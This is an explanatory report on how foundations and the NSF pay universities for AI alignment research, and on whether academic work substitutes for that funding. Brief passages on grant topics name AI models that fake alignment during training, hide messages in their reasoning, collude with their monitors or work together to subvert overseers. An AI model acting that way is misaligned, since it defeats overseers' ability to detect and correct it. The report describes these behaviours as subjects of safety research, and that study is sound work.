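# Safety-motivated funding of university alignment research, and whether academic output is a free substitute

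## What makes academic research a free substitute, and how university labs are paid

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. AI companies, nonprofit institutes and universities all do it. Since the mid-2010s, foundations and governments have paid university labs to do this research in order to reduce harm from advanced AI. Money given for that purpose is safety-motivated funding, whatever the recipient's own reasons for doing the work. Its funders include Open Philanthropy (a large American grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving), the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute.

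Professors also work on alignment, or on problems close to it, without any of this money. If science agencies are going to pay universities to work out why chatbots can be talked into dangerous answers, a foundation with a fixed budget would do better to spend on a problem that universities will leave alone, but it has to know which problems those are. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, by a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, gives the general advice to anticipate which research academia will cover and consider favoring work that differs substantially from it. One reader replied that safety donors should probably not fund a project that is already likely to win an academic grant.

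This advice treats academic output as a free substitute, meaning research that would appear without a given funder's money and serve the same purpose as research the funder might otherwise pay for. A paper isn't a free substitute if it costs the funder nothing but misses the problem the funder cares about, or if it solves that problem but depended on safety-motivated funding. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of who pays for what in a university lab.

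### How a machine learning lab pays its way

The details differ by country, and the American system is the best documented. Universities there pay professors for the teaching year. At most large research universities, professors get their summer pay from grants, and the NSF covers at most two months of it a year. Doctoral students, who run most of the experiments, are a bigger cost.

*Funding*, a chapter of advice for professors by a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, calculates the cost of a PhD student using figures from 2022. One student for one year costs $40,000 in salary, $12,000 in benefits such as health insurance, and about $11,300 in tuition. Two conference trips bring the direct cost to about $67,000. The university then adds nearly $33,000 in overhead, a charge for buildings, libraries and administration, set at 58.5% of direct costs other than tuition. The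 total is $100,000 per student per year, or about $500,000 for a dissertation. *The PhD Application from a Faculty's Perspective* (2024), a note by another professor, also puts the cost at around $100,000 a year, or $500,000 to $600,000 for a doctorate of five to six years.

A hypothetical Professor Haas studies why image classifiers fail on noisy pictures. She is her lab's principal investigator, the academic who leads a funded project and is responsible for it. A foundation publishes a call for proposals, an invitation to apply that states the topics, sums and conditions. Haas applies and wins $500,000 to study whether language models conceal what they know, enough to fund one dissertation at the Texas rate.

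She may get more than that, because safety foundations pay less overhead. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps universities' overhead at 10% of direct costs, and Schmidt Sciences sets the same cap. At that rate, a student-year on the Texas budget costs about $74,000, so $500,000 covers nearly seven instead of five. The university's building costs don't fall, so it makes up the difference. An unrestricted gift pays for even more because it usually carries no overhead, and it usually has no deadline.

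The Texas budget includes nothing for computing, but a lab that studies large language models needs a lot of it, through processors or paid access to commercial models. It sometimes also needs engineers to keep the experiments running. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offers money for computing or time on its own machines, credits with frontier model companies, and help from software engineers. For some projects, this support may matter more than money for salaries.

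Some students don't depend on an outside grant. According to the Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support*, US departments used institutional funds to pay 99% of their teaching assistants and 40% of their research assistants in 2025. External money paid for the other 60% of research assistants. Princeton Computer Science's *Funding* page describes a typical sequence of a university fellowship in the first year, then a mix of teaching and research posts. A first-year student on a fellowship can work on alignment without a funder's approval if an adviser agrees.

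New professors have a similar freedom. The start-up package a university gives a new hire to set up a lab comes with fewer restrictions than a government grant, though the professor usually has to spend it before tenure. Across all fields, universities spent $30.2 billion of their own funds on research in fiscal 2024, including start-up packages, seed grants and tuition for research students, according to the Association of American Universities. These funds are the most plausible source of alignment research that no outside funder paid for.

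Haas's grant is small compared with sums like these. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* shows that the median US computing department spent $9.2 million of external research money in 2025. The grant's $500,000, spread over five years, is about 1% of that each year. The rest of a department's funding can change too. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed rules that would put federal grants under more political review and make them easier to cancel. Knott's *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reported that Congress delayed the rules until at least mid-December, but that several agencies began writing their own versions. The NSF was one of them, and eleven days later Knott's *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (2026) reported that it had retreated. A separate attempt to cap overhead at 15% ended in April 2026, after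 universities had won all four lawsuits, according to ACE's *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates* (2026). But the president's budget request for 2027 also includes the cap, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026). Any forecast of what universities will do without money from safety funders therefore depends partly on ordinary science funding.

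### Two motives and a result

People who argue about academic alignment research often confuse three things: the funder's reason for paying, the researcher's reason for doing the work, and whether the result helps. The funder and the researcher may each be motivated by safety or by something else, so their motives alone give four combinations.

Funders motivated by safety sometimes support researchers who share their concern, as Open Philanthropy did when it helped to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. They also sometimes fund researchers who don't share it. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, gave out AI safety grants in 2015, some of the recipients were academics from outside the safety community whose research happened to look relevant.

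Sometimes the reverse happens, and a professor who worries about advanced AI pays a student from an ordinary NSF award. One reader of the Amsterdam student's essay suggested that alignment academics try traditional funders first and leave safety money to independent researchers, who have fewer places to apply. Finally, some relevant work is done without anyone having safety in mind. Leech's essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) lists inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. He also points to Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which at the time worked on many relevant topics without mentioning alignment.

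Leech counts safety-motivated work at universities as part of the dedicated safety effort and leaves it out of his academic total. This sensibly avoids counting the work twice, but it sorts work by the community it comes from, and a funder who wants to know which work is free has to sort by who paid. Haas's project cost the foundation $500,000 whether or not she cares about AI risk, and the worried professor's work cost it nothing because an NSF award paid for it.

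Neither motive determines whether the work is useful. One commenter on Leech's essay thought that alignment needs focused attention, and that people working toward other goals will probably not help much with some of the core problems. Another wondered how much usefulness a researcher loses by working on a relevant topic without knowing about the risk. He wrote that the loss might be 10%, but that 98% would not greatly surprise him. With that much uncertainty, the number of free papers is a poor measure of how much of the needed alignment work they do.

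### Free to whom

Suppose a government safety program, rather than the foundation, pays Haas her $500,000. The foundation gets the research without paying for it, but does that make the research free?

Charity evaluators have met this problem too, because the cost of saving a life depends on whose money they count and how it would otherwise have been spent. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives a hypothetical example in which a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Otherwise, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250. If we count all the money, each life costs $10. If we discount the government's money by half, because its alternative was half as effective, each life costs $7.50. GiveWell prefers to count only the charity's $5,000 and subtract the 250 lives the government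 would have saved anyway, which gives about $6.67 per life.

Haas's government-funded project likewise costs the foundation nothing, but it costs the safety field as a whole up to $500,000, since the program could have given that money to another safety lab. If she had instead won an ordinary NSF award ahead of a colleague who studies databases, the project would be close to free for the safety field, because database research would have lost the money.

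"Everyone concerned with safety" is an idealization. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, uses a similar one when it models displaced donations. It assumes a collective of funders who all want the most impact and agree on what is cost-effective. Government program officers and foundation staff do not agree to that extent, and a government might have spent the money on something unrelated to safety. Still, the two viewpoints suit different decisions. A foundation planning next year's grants can take the government's safety program as given and fund around it. That assumption does not support the argument that society can leave alignment to the universities, since the argument would rely on work that exists only because someone decided not to do that.

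### What $500,000 can change

Even when the foundation does pay Haas, it may not get $500,000 worth of new research. The usual measure is additionality, the share of funded work that nobody would have done, or done as soon or as well, without the grant. *Additionality* (Breitenfellner and Gohm, 2025) illustrates this with a green bond for wind turbines, which adds nothing if the company would have built the turbines anyway. If Haas's grant pays for five student-years, but her student would have spent two of them on the same project regardless, living on a fellowship and teaching pay, additionality is three-fifths. Nobody can observe what the lab would have done without the grant, so, as Frontier Economics notes in *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024), the counterfactual has to be estimated.

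In the worst case, Haas never planned to change her work on noisy pictures, and she describes it as alignment research because the call asks for alignment research. This is relabelling, which means describing work a lab would have done anyway in the words of a funder's call. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* expected that universities given money for an endowed chair in the subject would let professors carry on as before and add the right words to press releases. He was less worried about grants for a named project, which a funder can judge on its merits. A commenter on Leech's essay knew of people in France who had won AI funding for a project that he thought useless for AI. These are anecdotes and suspicions, so we can't tell from them how common relabelling is.

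However, the relabelled $500,000 pays a student whom Haas would otherwise have paid from another grant, so that grant can now support a second student. In effect, the foundation has paid for whatever the second student does. Grant rules limit this, since a professor cannot charge a student to a grant on an unrelated topic, but relabelling is easy when the topics are closely related.

If the grant does move Haas from noisy pictures to concealment in language models, it is steering her, which means changing a researcher's topic rather than adding a researcher. Her attention shifts from image robustness to alignment, so if her old topic was itself of some use for safety, the net gain is smaller than it looks. Some evidence suggests that researchers do adapt their work to funding. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, cites evidence that academics who must compete for funds tend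 to fit their agendas to funding programs and avoid risky projects. *How to measure Keynesian beauty contests*, an online discussion, quotes a survey of scientists who had received Fast Grants, in which 78% said they would change their research program "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. However, a grant only loosely commits a researcher to a topic. In interviews with 21 biomedical researchers for the Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction*, changes of course between grant and publication were common. None of this evidence comes from machine learning.

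After the five years, Haas's student graduates, becomes a professor elsewhere, and spends a start-up package on further studies of concealment. Those papers acknowledge no safety funder, but they would probably not exist without the original $500,000. They are induced output, meaning papers that no safety funder paid for but that exist because earlier safety funding trained their authors or made the topic respectable. Whether they count as free depends on when the decision is made. A foundation setting this year's budget has already spent the $500,000, and the new papers cost it nothing more. An estimate of what universities would have done with no safety money should exclude them, but a count based on acknowledgments would wrongly include them.

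Other funders may also react to the grant. An NSF panel might see that Haas already has $500,000 and give its award to someone else. This is called crowding out, when one funder's money causes others to give less to the same work. The panel might instead back a larger project because of her first results, which is called crowding in. GiveWell estimates the probability of such reactions. In 2018 its staff estimated a 70% chance that a marginal malaria-drug program would go unfunded without the charity they recommended, but only a 40% chance for a marginal distribution of bednets, which had more alternative funders. If there were a 20% chance that the NSF would have paid for all of Haas's project, the foundation's $500,000 would buy an expected $400,000 of additional work on it, plus whatever the NSF funded instead. GiveWell concedes that such figures involve more guesswork than most of its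 analysis.

### Judging papers and predicting them

Some researchers think the safety community should judge work by its technical content rather than its motive. Some research done for other reasons is more relevant to safety than research done for safety's sake. Motives are also hard to judge from outside, because a single paper may reflect a professor's worry about AI, a student's tastes, and an interesting problem. If Haas's method detects that a model is concealing information, it does so whether or not she has ever thought about catastrophe.

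This rule seems right for judging finished papers, but the funder is deciding about papers that do not exist yet, so there is no technical content to inspect. The funder can look instead at what will motivate people to write them. A professor who studies concealment because it is a good puzzle will stay while it yields publications, and may leave when another puzzle yields more. A professor who is worried about the outcome has a reason to stay for the tedious or unfashionable part.

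One commenter on the Amsterdam student's essay predicted where new safety money would go, based on publication incentives. He argued that serious AI venues mostly accept demonstrations that something works or theories of something already observed. He therefore expected the money to go to making current systems follow their trainers' intentions, to responsible use, and to traditional hazard analysis. He thought aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humans would probably get nothing, because he could not see how a student would publish enough on it to fill a dissertation. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call is evidence against that last prediction, since one of its three aims is the oversight of systems with superhuman capabilities. But Schmidt Sciences is paying to reduce risk, and the prediction may still hold for funders with other motives, whose money would have to produce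 any free substitute.

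## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving: from a few centers to open calls

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, began funding work on the risks of advanced AI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of AI safety donors, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave the field $400 million in 2025 and that the next largest donor, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. Coefficient Giving's grants are therefore a good place to look for evidence of whether safety-motivated funding accounts for much of the alignment research at universities.

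In its early years, Open Philanthropy mostly chose its academic grantees one at a time, picking centers, students or professors it already thought well of. Since late 2023 it has also published open calls, which reach professors it has never met.

### Centers and students

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition for AI safety grants. A year and a half into the projects, Daniel Dewey reviewed them for the foundation. He thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and he thought they probably would not have happened without the competition. Dewey had little confidence in these judgments because he had not evaluated the projects in depth. The foundation was also reviewing a competition it had helped to pay for.

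In 2016 the foundation gave about $5.6 million to help Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and in 2021 it renewed its support with about $11.4 million. In 2018 it began a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning, with seven students in the first group. Like university fellowships, these awards left students freer to choose an unusual topic.

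Open Philanthropy also gave professors money to hire students. In 2019 it recommended $1,111,000 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's group, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. At $74,000 per student-year, the Texas price with 10% overhead, that would support five students at a time. The students were to work on robustness, value learning (getting a system to learn what people want) and aggregating preferences, among other topics. Additionality probably varied within the grant. Many machine learning researchers cared about robustness for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, so a science agency might have paid for that part. It is harder to name another funder that would have paid for the rest in 2019.

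In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger explains that the field was so small in those years that the foundation mainly funded training programs and young research centers and left them free to explore. His favorite example is MATS, a training program outside the degree system. It received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of students connected with Stanford, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

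Some induced output presumably starts in programs like this, when alumni go on to doctorates that universities pay for.

### The benchmark call of 2023

Open Philanthropy opened two calls for proposals in November 2023, to academics and anyone else. One was for research on the real-world effects of language models and closed after $2 million of grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*. The other, much larger call was for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) to measure the abilities of LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model connected to a program that carries out the actions it selects, such as opening a web page or running code.

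The foundation hoped to settle whether AI agents would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, as some experts thought, or have only a modest effect on a few sectors, as others expected. Existing benchmarks couldn't settle this because most of them posed self-contained questions, games or simple errands on the web. Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that come up in real professions, the hardest of which would take a human expert a few hours or more. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project and closed the call in July 2024 after giving out $25 million.

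Universities received at least eight of the grants:

| University | Project leaders | What the benchmark measures | Grant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Percy Liang | Hacking | $2,937,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| New York University | Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton | Karthik Narasimhan | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | Open Philanthropy |
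| Stanford | Tatsunori Hashimoto | Generating ideas for machine learning research | $880,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton | Arvind Narayanan | AI research and development | $863,143 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley | Koushik Sen | Software engineering | $739,866 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Graham Neubig | Web-based office work | $547,452 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge | Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke | Data science | $517,693 | Open Philanthropy |

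These grants add up to $9.6 million, or 38% of the call. That is a minimum, since other universities may have received grants too.

Strictly speaking, none of this was alignment research. Open Philanthropy excluded proposals to measure models' alignment, values or ethics, or to test whether agents refuse harmful requests. It wanted to know how competent agents are when they don't refuse. The funding was still motivated by safety, because the foundation believed that good safety policy depends on good forecasts of what agents will be able to do.

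### The dispute over the Princeton grant

The grant to Princeton dates from May 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*. Its $1,045,620 would pay for 14 student-years at $74,000 each, though a project like this also spends heavily on computing. Two months later, defun (2024), a pseudonymous poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* that at least two of the benchmark grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. Narasimhan's online profile listed building intelligent agents as his goal. Neubig, at Carnegie Mellon, had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main product was an open-source agent that writes software on its own.

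The worry in the post is that money meant to reduce risk was advancing AI capabilities. The same facts also raise a doubt about additionality, because people who build software agents need good tests of them and so have their own reasons to make such tests. The foundation did not have to steer Narasimhan's group toward software-engineering benchmarks. The group had released SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source code, in October 2023, a month before the call opened.

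Open Philanthropy had anticipated the first worry. It ruled out proposals whose main aim was a better agent, although it accepted that some projects would improve agents incidentally, since a benchmark needs at least one working agent to try it on. Max Nadeau, a member of the grantmaking staff, told applicants in a webinar that most of the effort should go into measurement. The foundation also considered whether the benchmarks themselves would speed up dangerous AI by giving developers a target or attracting investment. Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, asked 47 senior people working on existential risk from AI about this before she launched it. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. A critic objected that Cotra had chosen the respondents herself, that the survey was not anonymous, and that she had a lot of influence over funding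 in their field.

A commenter called Owen gave the fullest reply to defun. He thought it could be right to fund the good part of a lab's work even if the lab also does harmful work. He saw a risk that the grant would end up subsidizing the harmful part. That risk is greatest when the funder can't tell whether it got what it paid for, but with a benchmark it usually can. He also thought "advancing capabilities" was too crude a category, because it includes work that is among the most useful people could do and work that is among the most harmful.

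Owen did not expect the new benchmark to speed developers up much, because without it they would have targeted another that was about as good. He thought it was closer to irreplaceable as a way of showing the world what agents can do.

This argument holds only if the benchmark was replaceable for developers but new for everyone else. Both could be true if the benchmarks developers would have made anyway were too narrow to inform anyone else, and Open Philanthropy did think most existing benchmarks were too narrow. The argument is less convincing for software engineering, where the Princeton group had already published a test built from real code. It is more convincing for the hacking benchmarks. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the funded benchmarks to help measure whether AI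 can assist with cyberattacks and the creation of pandemics.

The complaints that the Princeton grant wasted money and that it risked accelerating agents are also hard to reconcile. If the lab would have built much the same benchmark without the foundation, the grant wasted money but did little to accelerate agents. The risk of acceleration is real if the grant made a big difference, but then the money wasn't wasted. Both complaints can hold only if the lab would have paid for the benchmark from another source, so that the grant freed that money for its next project, which in a lab that builds agents may well be a better agent. Nothing public shows whether this happened at Princeton.

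Readers of the post also argued about the size of the grants. The poster noted that Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, was offering about $100,000 for a six-month contract to lead a mathematics benchmark. Owen agreed that the university grants seemed a bit high, but thought they were normal for academia. He wrote that a funder usually can't get the work done for the cost of the salaries alone, unless someone good happens to want to do it anyway. He was mildly skeptical of the grants overall because he suspected that most such projects turn out underwhelming.

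Another commenter on *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* cared less about the benchmarks than about recruitment. He thought the two grants, $1.5 million in total, were probably not cost-effective if they led to one additional person working on AI safety a year later, but almost certainly were if they led to ten. On this view, the main reason to fund an agent-builder is the chance of steering people into safety work, and the benchmark is secondary.

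### Counting the money

Berger put Open Philanthropy's 2024 total for technical AI safety research at roughly $50 million. A year later, Coefficient Giving reported $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS's description of a fellowship with the team that makes these grants, gives a matching figure of more than $150 million.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives a much lower figure for 2024, around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects. Transformer is an AI news outlet that gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's own totals show funding rising about three and a half times from 2024 to 2025. Comparing Transformer's 2024 figure with the foundation's 2025 total would instead suggest a thirteenfold rise.

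Most of the gap comes from what each count includes. Roughly $25 million of the 2024 total went to agent benchmarks, which measure capabilities and so don't belong in a count of alignment and oversight. That leaves more than $20 million, still well above $12 million. Transformer may have left out other topics that the foundation counts as technical safety, such as some interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model). It may also have missed grants. Berger warned that the public database generally omits money the foundation directs for donors other than Good Ventures, and these donors supplied about 15% of its funds across all causes in 2024.

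Two larger totals have also been published. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The $400 million in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* comes from the 226 grants for 2025 that the compiler found listed publicly under two of the foundation's funds. Since Coefficient Giving made more than 200 grants in technical safety alone that year, the public list is probably missing quite a few.

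None of these totals separates universities from other grantees. For 2024, the eight benchmark grants alone come to about a fifth of the technical total, so the university share was probably at least that. For 2025, too few university grants have been published to estimate even a rough minimum.

Some of the money also reaches universities indirectly. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes how the safety research nonprofit passes on $12 million from Open Philanthropy to academics and independent researchers nominated by trusted experts. Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, for example, received funding to work on explaining the decisions of systems that play chess or Go better than any human. His money would appear under FAR.AI in a list of the foundation's grantees. The foundation also gave $5 million to a National Science Foundation program, which passed it on to universities under the agency's name.

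### The call of February 2025

By early 2025 the foundation thought it had fallen behind. Berger wrote that its spending on technical safety had been "too slow" because it had struggled to hire qualified senior people and its past technical grants had been disappointing. He thought it had then failed to notice how quickly better AI was raising the value of technical research. Models had become capable enough for researchers to test predictions about misbehavior on them directly. There may also have been too few good projects to fund. One of the foundation's grantmakers had written that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were excellent and ready to start.

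A call for proposals is one way to make more of them. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) the foundation expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and had substantially more available if the applications were good. It listed 21 research areas in five groups:

- Adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to make a model behave safely and another looks for inputs that break it.
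- Sophisticated misbehavior, such as a model that pretends to be aligned during training, or hides messages in its written reasoning.
- Model transparency, which uses a network's internal activity to predict, monitor or change what it does.
- Trust from first principles, which seeks theories that predict a model's behavior without anyone having to understand it in detail.
- Alternative approaches, which covers conceptual work on the risks and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligent systems.

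The foundation starred eight areas as its favorites. It marked three others with a dagger, meaning that proposals in them faced a high bar and that applicants with a choice should avoid them. It conceded that the list favored topics its evaluators knew, and that these were not necessarily the most important.

Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, which the foundation expected to answer within two weeks. If it liked the idea, it invited a full proposal and aimed to decide about two months after receiving it. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants could request money for computing or access to commercial models, for salaries on a single project of six months to two years, or to found a research organization. Graduate students could apply too. The foundation described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was, and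 told people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept the money.

### How the call steers

Open Philanthropy wanted to bring new researchers into alignment as well as get more work from existing ones. It invited applications from people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and said it had seen many researchers switch into safety research and do impactful work. It advised experts to start with the list of topics and newcomers to start with an explanation of why the foundation was worried.

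That account described two threat models, or scenarios of how harm might occur. In one, companies and governments give important roles to AI agents of roughly human ability, and some of the agents have picked up goals that conflict with their developers' goals. In the other, AI becomes far more capable than people, and the techniques that controlled earlier systems stop working because they relied on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to these scenarios. It also steered some projects directly by returning expressions of interest with an invitation to revise and resubmit, and it kept the form open for three extra months for those applicants.

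The start-up packages are probably the most ambitious feature. The foundation offered them to new faculty and to people still looking for a faculty job. New professors have no lab and few commitments, and their first few students will largely determine what the lab is known for. A grant at this stage could influence a decade of work, much of it induced output.

The threat models alone are a weak defense against relabelling, because Open Philanthropy published them in full and any competent grant writer can produce a paragraph that echoes them. The specific topics are a stronger defense, though some are much stronger than others. Two topics that the foundation starred show the difference. Professor Haas could easily present her work on noisy pictures as research on "alternatives to adversarial training", since people in her field have done adversarial training, which means training a model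 on inputs designed to fool it, for years. She would have a harder time with control evaluations, which test whether AI systems could work together to subvert the people overseeing them, because very little ordinary computer science can pass for that.

A commenter on the Amsterdam student's essay predicted that research on aligning fully autonomous agents would go unfunded, and the daggers bear on that prediction. Two of the three discouraged areas were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, while the third was building more transparent kinds of language model. Yet Open Philanthropy also wrote that it was far from confident that any existing technique would hold up for superhuman systems, and that the problem seemed to need fundamental research. It may have expected few good proposals on these topics, or doubted its ability to judge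 them. Either way, if the largest safety funder is this cautious about such work, a funder with no particular concern about superintelligence is unlikely to pay for much of it, so academic output is unlikely to be a free substitute for safety funding here.

### What the money bought

Coefficient Giving says the call contributed to the rise from $46 million to $157 million. The $111 million increase is far more than the $40 million it had planned for the call. The foundation also changed how it approves grants to process the applications faster. It made more than 200 grants in 2025, averaging less than $800,000 each.

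One fairly typical grant went to a Canadian team led by Pascal Poupart, at the University of Waterloo, and Sriram Ganapathi, at Carleton University. Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced the award, $412,500 over two years, in December 2025. The two professors will work with their doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher to study orchestrators, systems that manage several AI agents working on a complex task. The team will use constraint learning, which means collecting examples of safe and unsafe behavior and using them to train the system to respect constraints that nobody has written down in full. It will then use the techniques to fine-tune the orchestrator. The researchers are most interested in unsafe behavior that is implicit or hard to identify in advance, such as a request that might lead the system to reveal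 private information.

This grant may have changed the lab's research less than the call's appeal to newcomers would suggest. Poupart had already co-written papers on learning constraints from demonstrations, so the language-model agents are newer to him than the method. The university's example is an insurance company that wants to automate underwriting and claims but worries about false information, privacy breaches and industry standards. The university does not mention AI systems that acquire goals of their own, the foundation's central concern. University press offices write for a general audience, so the proposal may have read quite differently. But insurers have their own reasons to want reliable agents, and a company or a science agency might have paid for a project described this way. If so, the grant's additionality is lower than its safety content suggests.

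Ohio State's grants look different. According to Ohio State University's *Event Recap* (2026), faculty there have received over $800,000 from the foundation for research on failures of generalization, unintended behavior by agents, and language models that collude with the systems monitoring them. Anyone who builds AI products might study the first two problems. But people mostly think of collusion with a monitor after reading the safety literature, and it is close to what the foundation asked for under control evaluations. It would be surprising if a lab had already planned to study it and lacked only the money.

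Berger has described the results of the 2025 expansion mainly by its size and speed, which is natural when its two-year projects have only recently begun. Papers will be easier to count. About 120 safety papers at machine learning conferences already credit Open Philanthropy, though that number does not measure how much of the work depended on its funding.

### Very large grants in 2026

The foundation's spending has since grown again. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for rigorous alignment research, under Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. That grant is slightly more than the foundation spent on all technical safety research in 2025. The foundation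 will also give Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three.

None of these three is a university. Coefficient Giving now says that its main constraint is staff time, and an investigator who spends a week on a professor's $400,000 proposal can't spend that week on a $70 million one. It also finds that helping to create new organizations takes far more work per dollar at first but can bring better results later. Its newest open call, described in *Project Tailwind*, is for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. All of this suggests that universities' share of the funding is falling. The amount they receive need not fall, because total funding has nearly tripled in a year, so their share could drop by almost two-thirds before professors as a group lost any money.

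One of the new grants does aim at academics. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision 12 days after the first conversation. This is a bolder attempt to steer researchers than anything in the 2025 call, because they would have to leave a different discipline. It also suggests that the foundation has become more willing to pay for theory.

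A professor with an ordinary project had fewer opportunities. Ohio State University reported that its head of foundation relations briefed the faculty in March 2026 and listed two Coefficient Giving programs as taking applications. They were for building up the field and for individuals changing careers. The open calls she presented for technical AI safety research came from Schmidt Sciences.

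## The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

In February 2023, nine months before its open calls on language models, Open Philanthropy joined the National Science Foundation in a public call for proposals. Their Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program offered American universities $20 million to find ways of guaranteeing that machine learning behaves safely. Engineering professors who would never look for money on a foundation's website routinely read NSF calls, so the partnership could reach many people Open Philanthropy did not know. Because the program combined safety-motivated money with ordinary science funding, it is hard to tell how much Open Philanthropy's money changed.

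### Who paid, and who decided

The NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $10 million in each of two fiscal years, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Professors could apply for a Foundation project of up to $800,000 over three years or a Synergy project of up to $1.5 million over four. The NSF planned up to five Foundation and four Synergy awards per deadline, which would total $10 million at the maximum sizes.

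The call carries the logos of both Open Philanthropy and its main funder, Good Ventures, but both logos probably refer to the same $5 million donation, which Open Philanthropy recommended for the program. If that donation was part of the advertised $20 million, the public paid the other $15 million, or $3 for every donated dollar.

The NSF ran the peer review and decided which proposals to fund. The donors, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, could observe the process and read the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. This kept applicants from gaining an advantage by recruiting a donor's employee. Giving the NSF control also meant that a foundation worried about catastrophe left the choice of projects to experts in whatever fields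 the proposals came from.

They also paid more for each student, because the NSF set no special limit on overhead for the program. At the Texas prices, $5 million pays for about 68 student-years with 10% overhead and 50 at the full rate. The foundation's money therefore bought about a quarter fewer student-years than direct grants would have. The partnership was worthwhile only if it brought in public money or researchers that the foundation couldn't have reached alone.

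The NSF spent three dollars for every dollar donated, but that ratio doesn't show that the donation caused the public spending. On its *Super Intelligence* page (the agency's new term for AI, under an executive order of September 2026), the NSF says it spends over $700 million a year on the subject. The public share of SLES was about $7.5 million a year, roughly 1% of that, so the NSF could have afforded the whole program by itself. If it would have funded the whole program without the donation, the donation freed $5 million of public money for other science and added nothing to safety research. If the NSF would otherwise have spent its $15 million on unrelated computer science, the $5 million donation led to $20 million of safety research.

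The donation's true effect may well be somewhere in between. Without the partnership, the NSF might have had no such program but still have funded some of the same professors through its existing ones. If $10 million of the public money would have gone to similar projects anyway, the donation added $10 million of research, half paid for by the foundation and half by public money that the NSF moved from other subjects. To judge how much would have gone to similar projects, we have to look at what the winners proposed and what they had been doing before.

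### How the NSF tried to screen out ordinary work

A learning-enabled system, such as a self-driving car or a program that helps diagnose patients, has machine learning built into it. Applicants had to define safety for the whole system in plain English, precisely enough to prove or test. They also had to list the conditions under which the system would be safe, describe tools for checking that it was, and plan a rigorous trial of those tools. For a delivery drone, the safety property might be that it never comes within two meters of a person, as long as the wind stays below a certain speed. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual system. The NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section.

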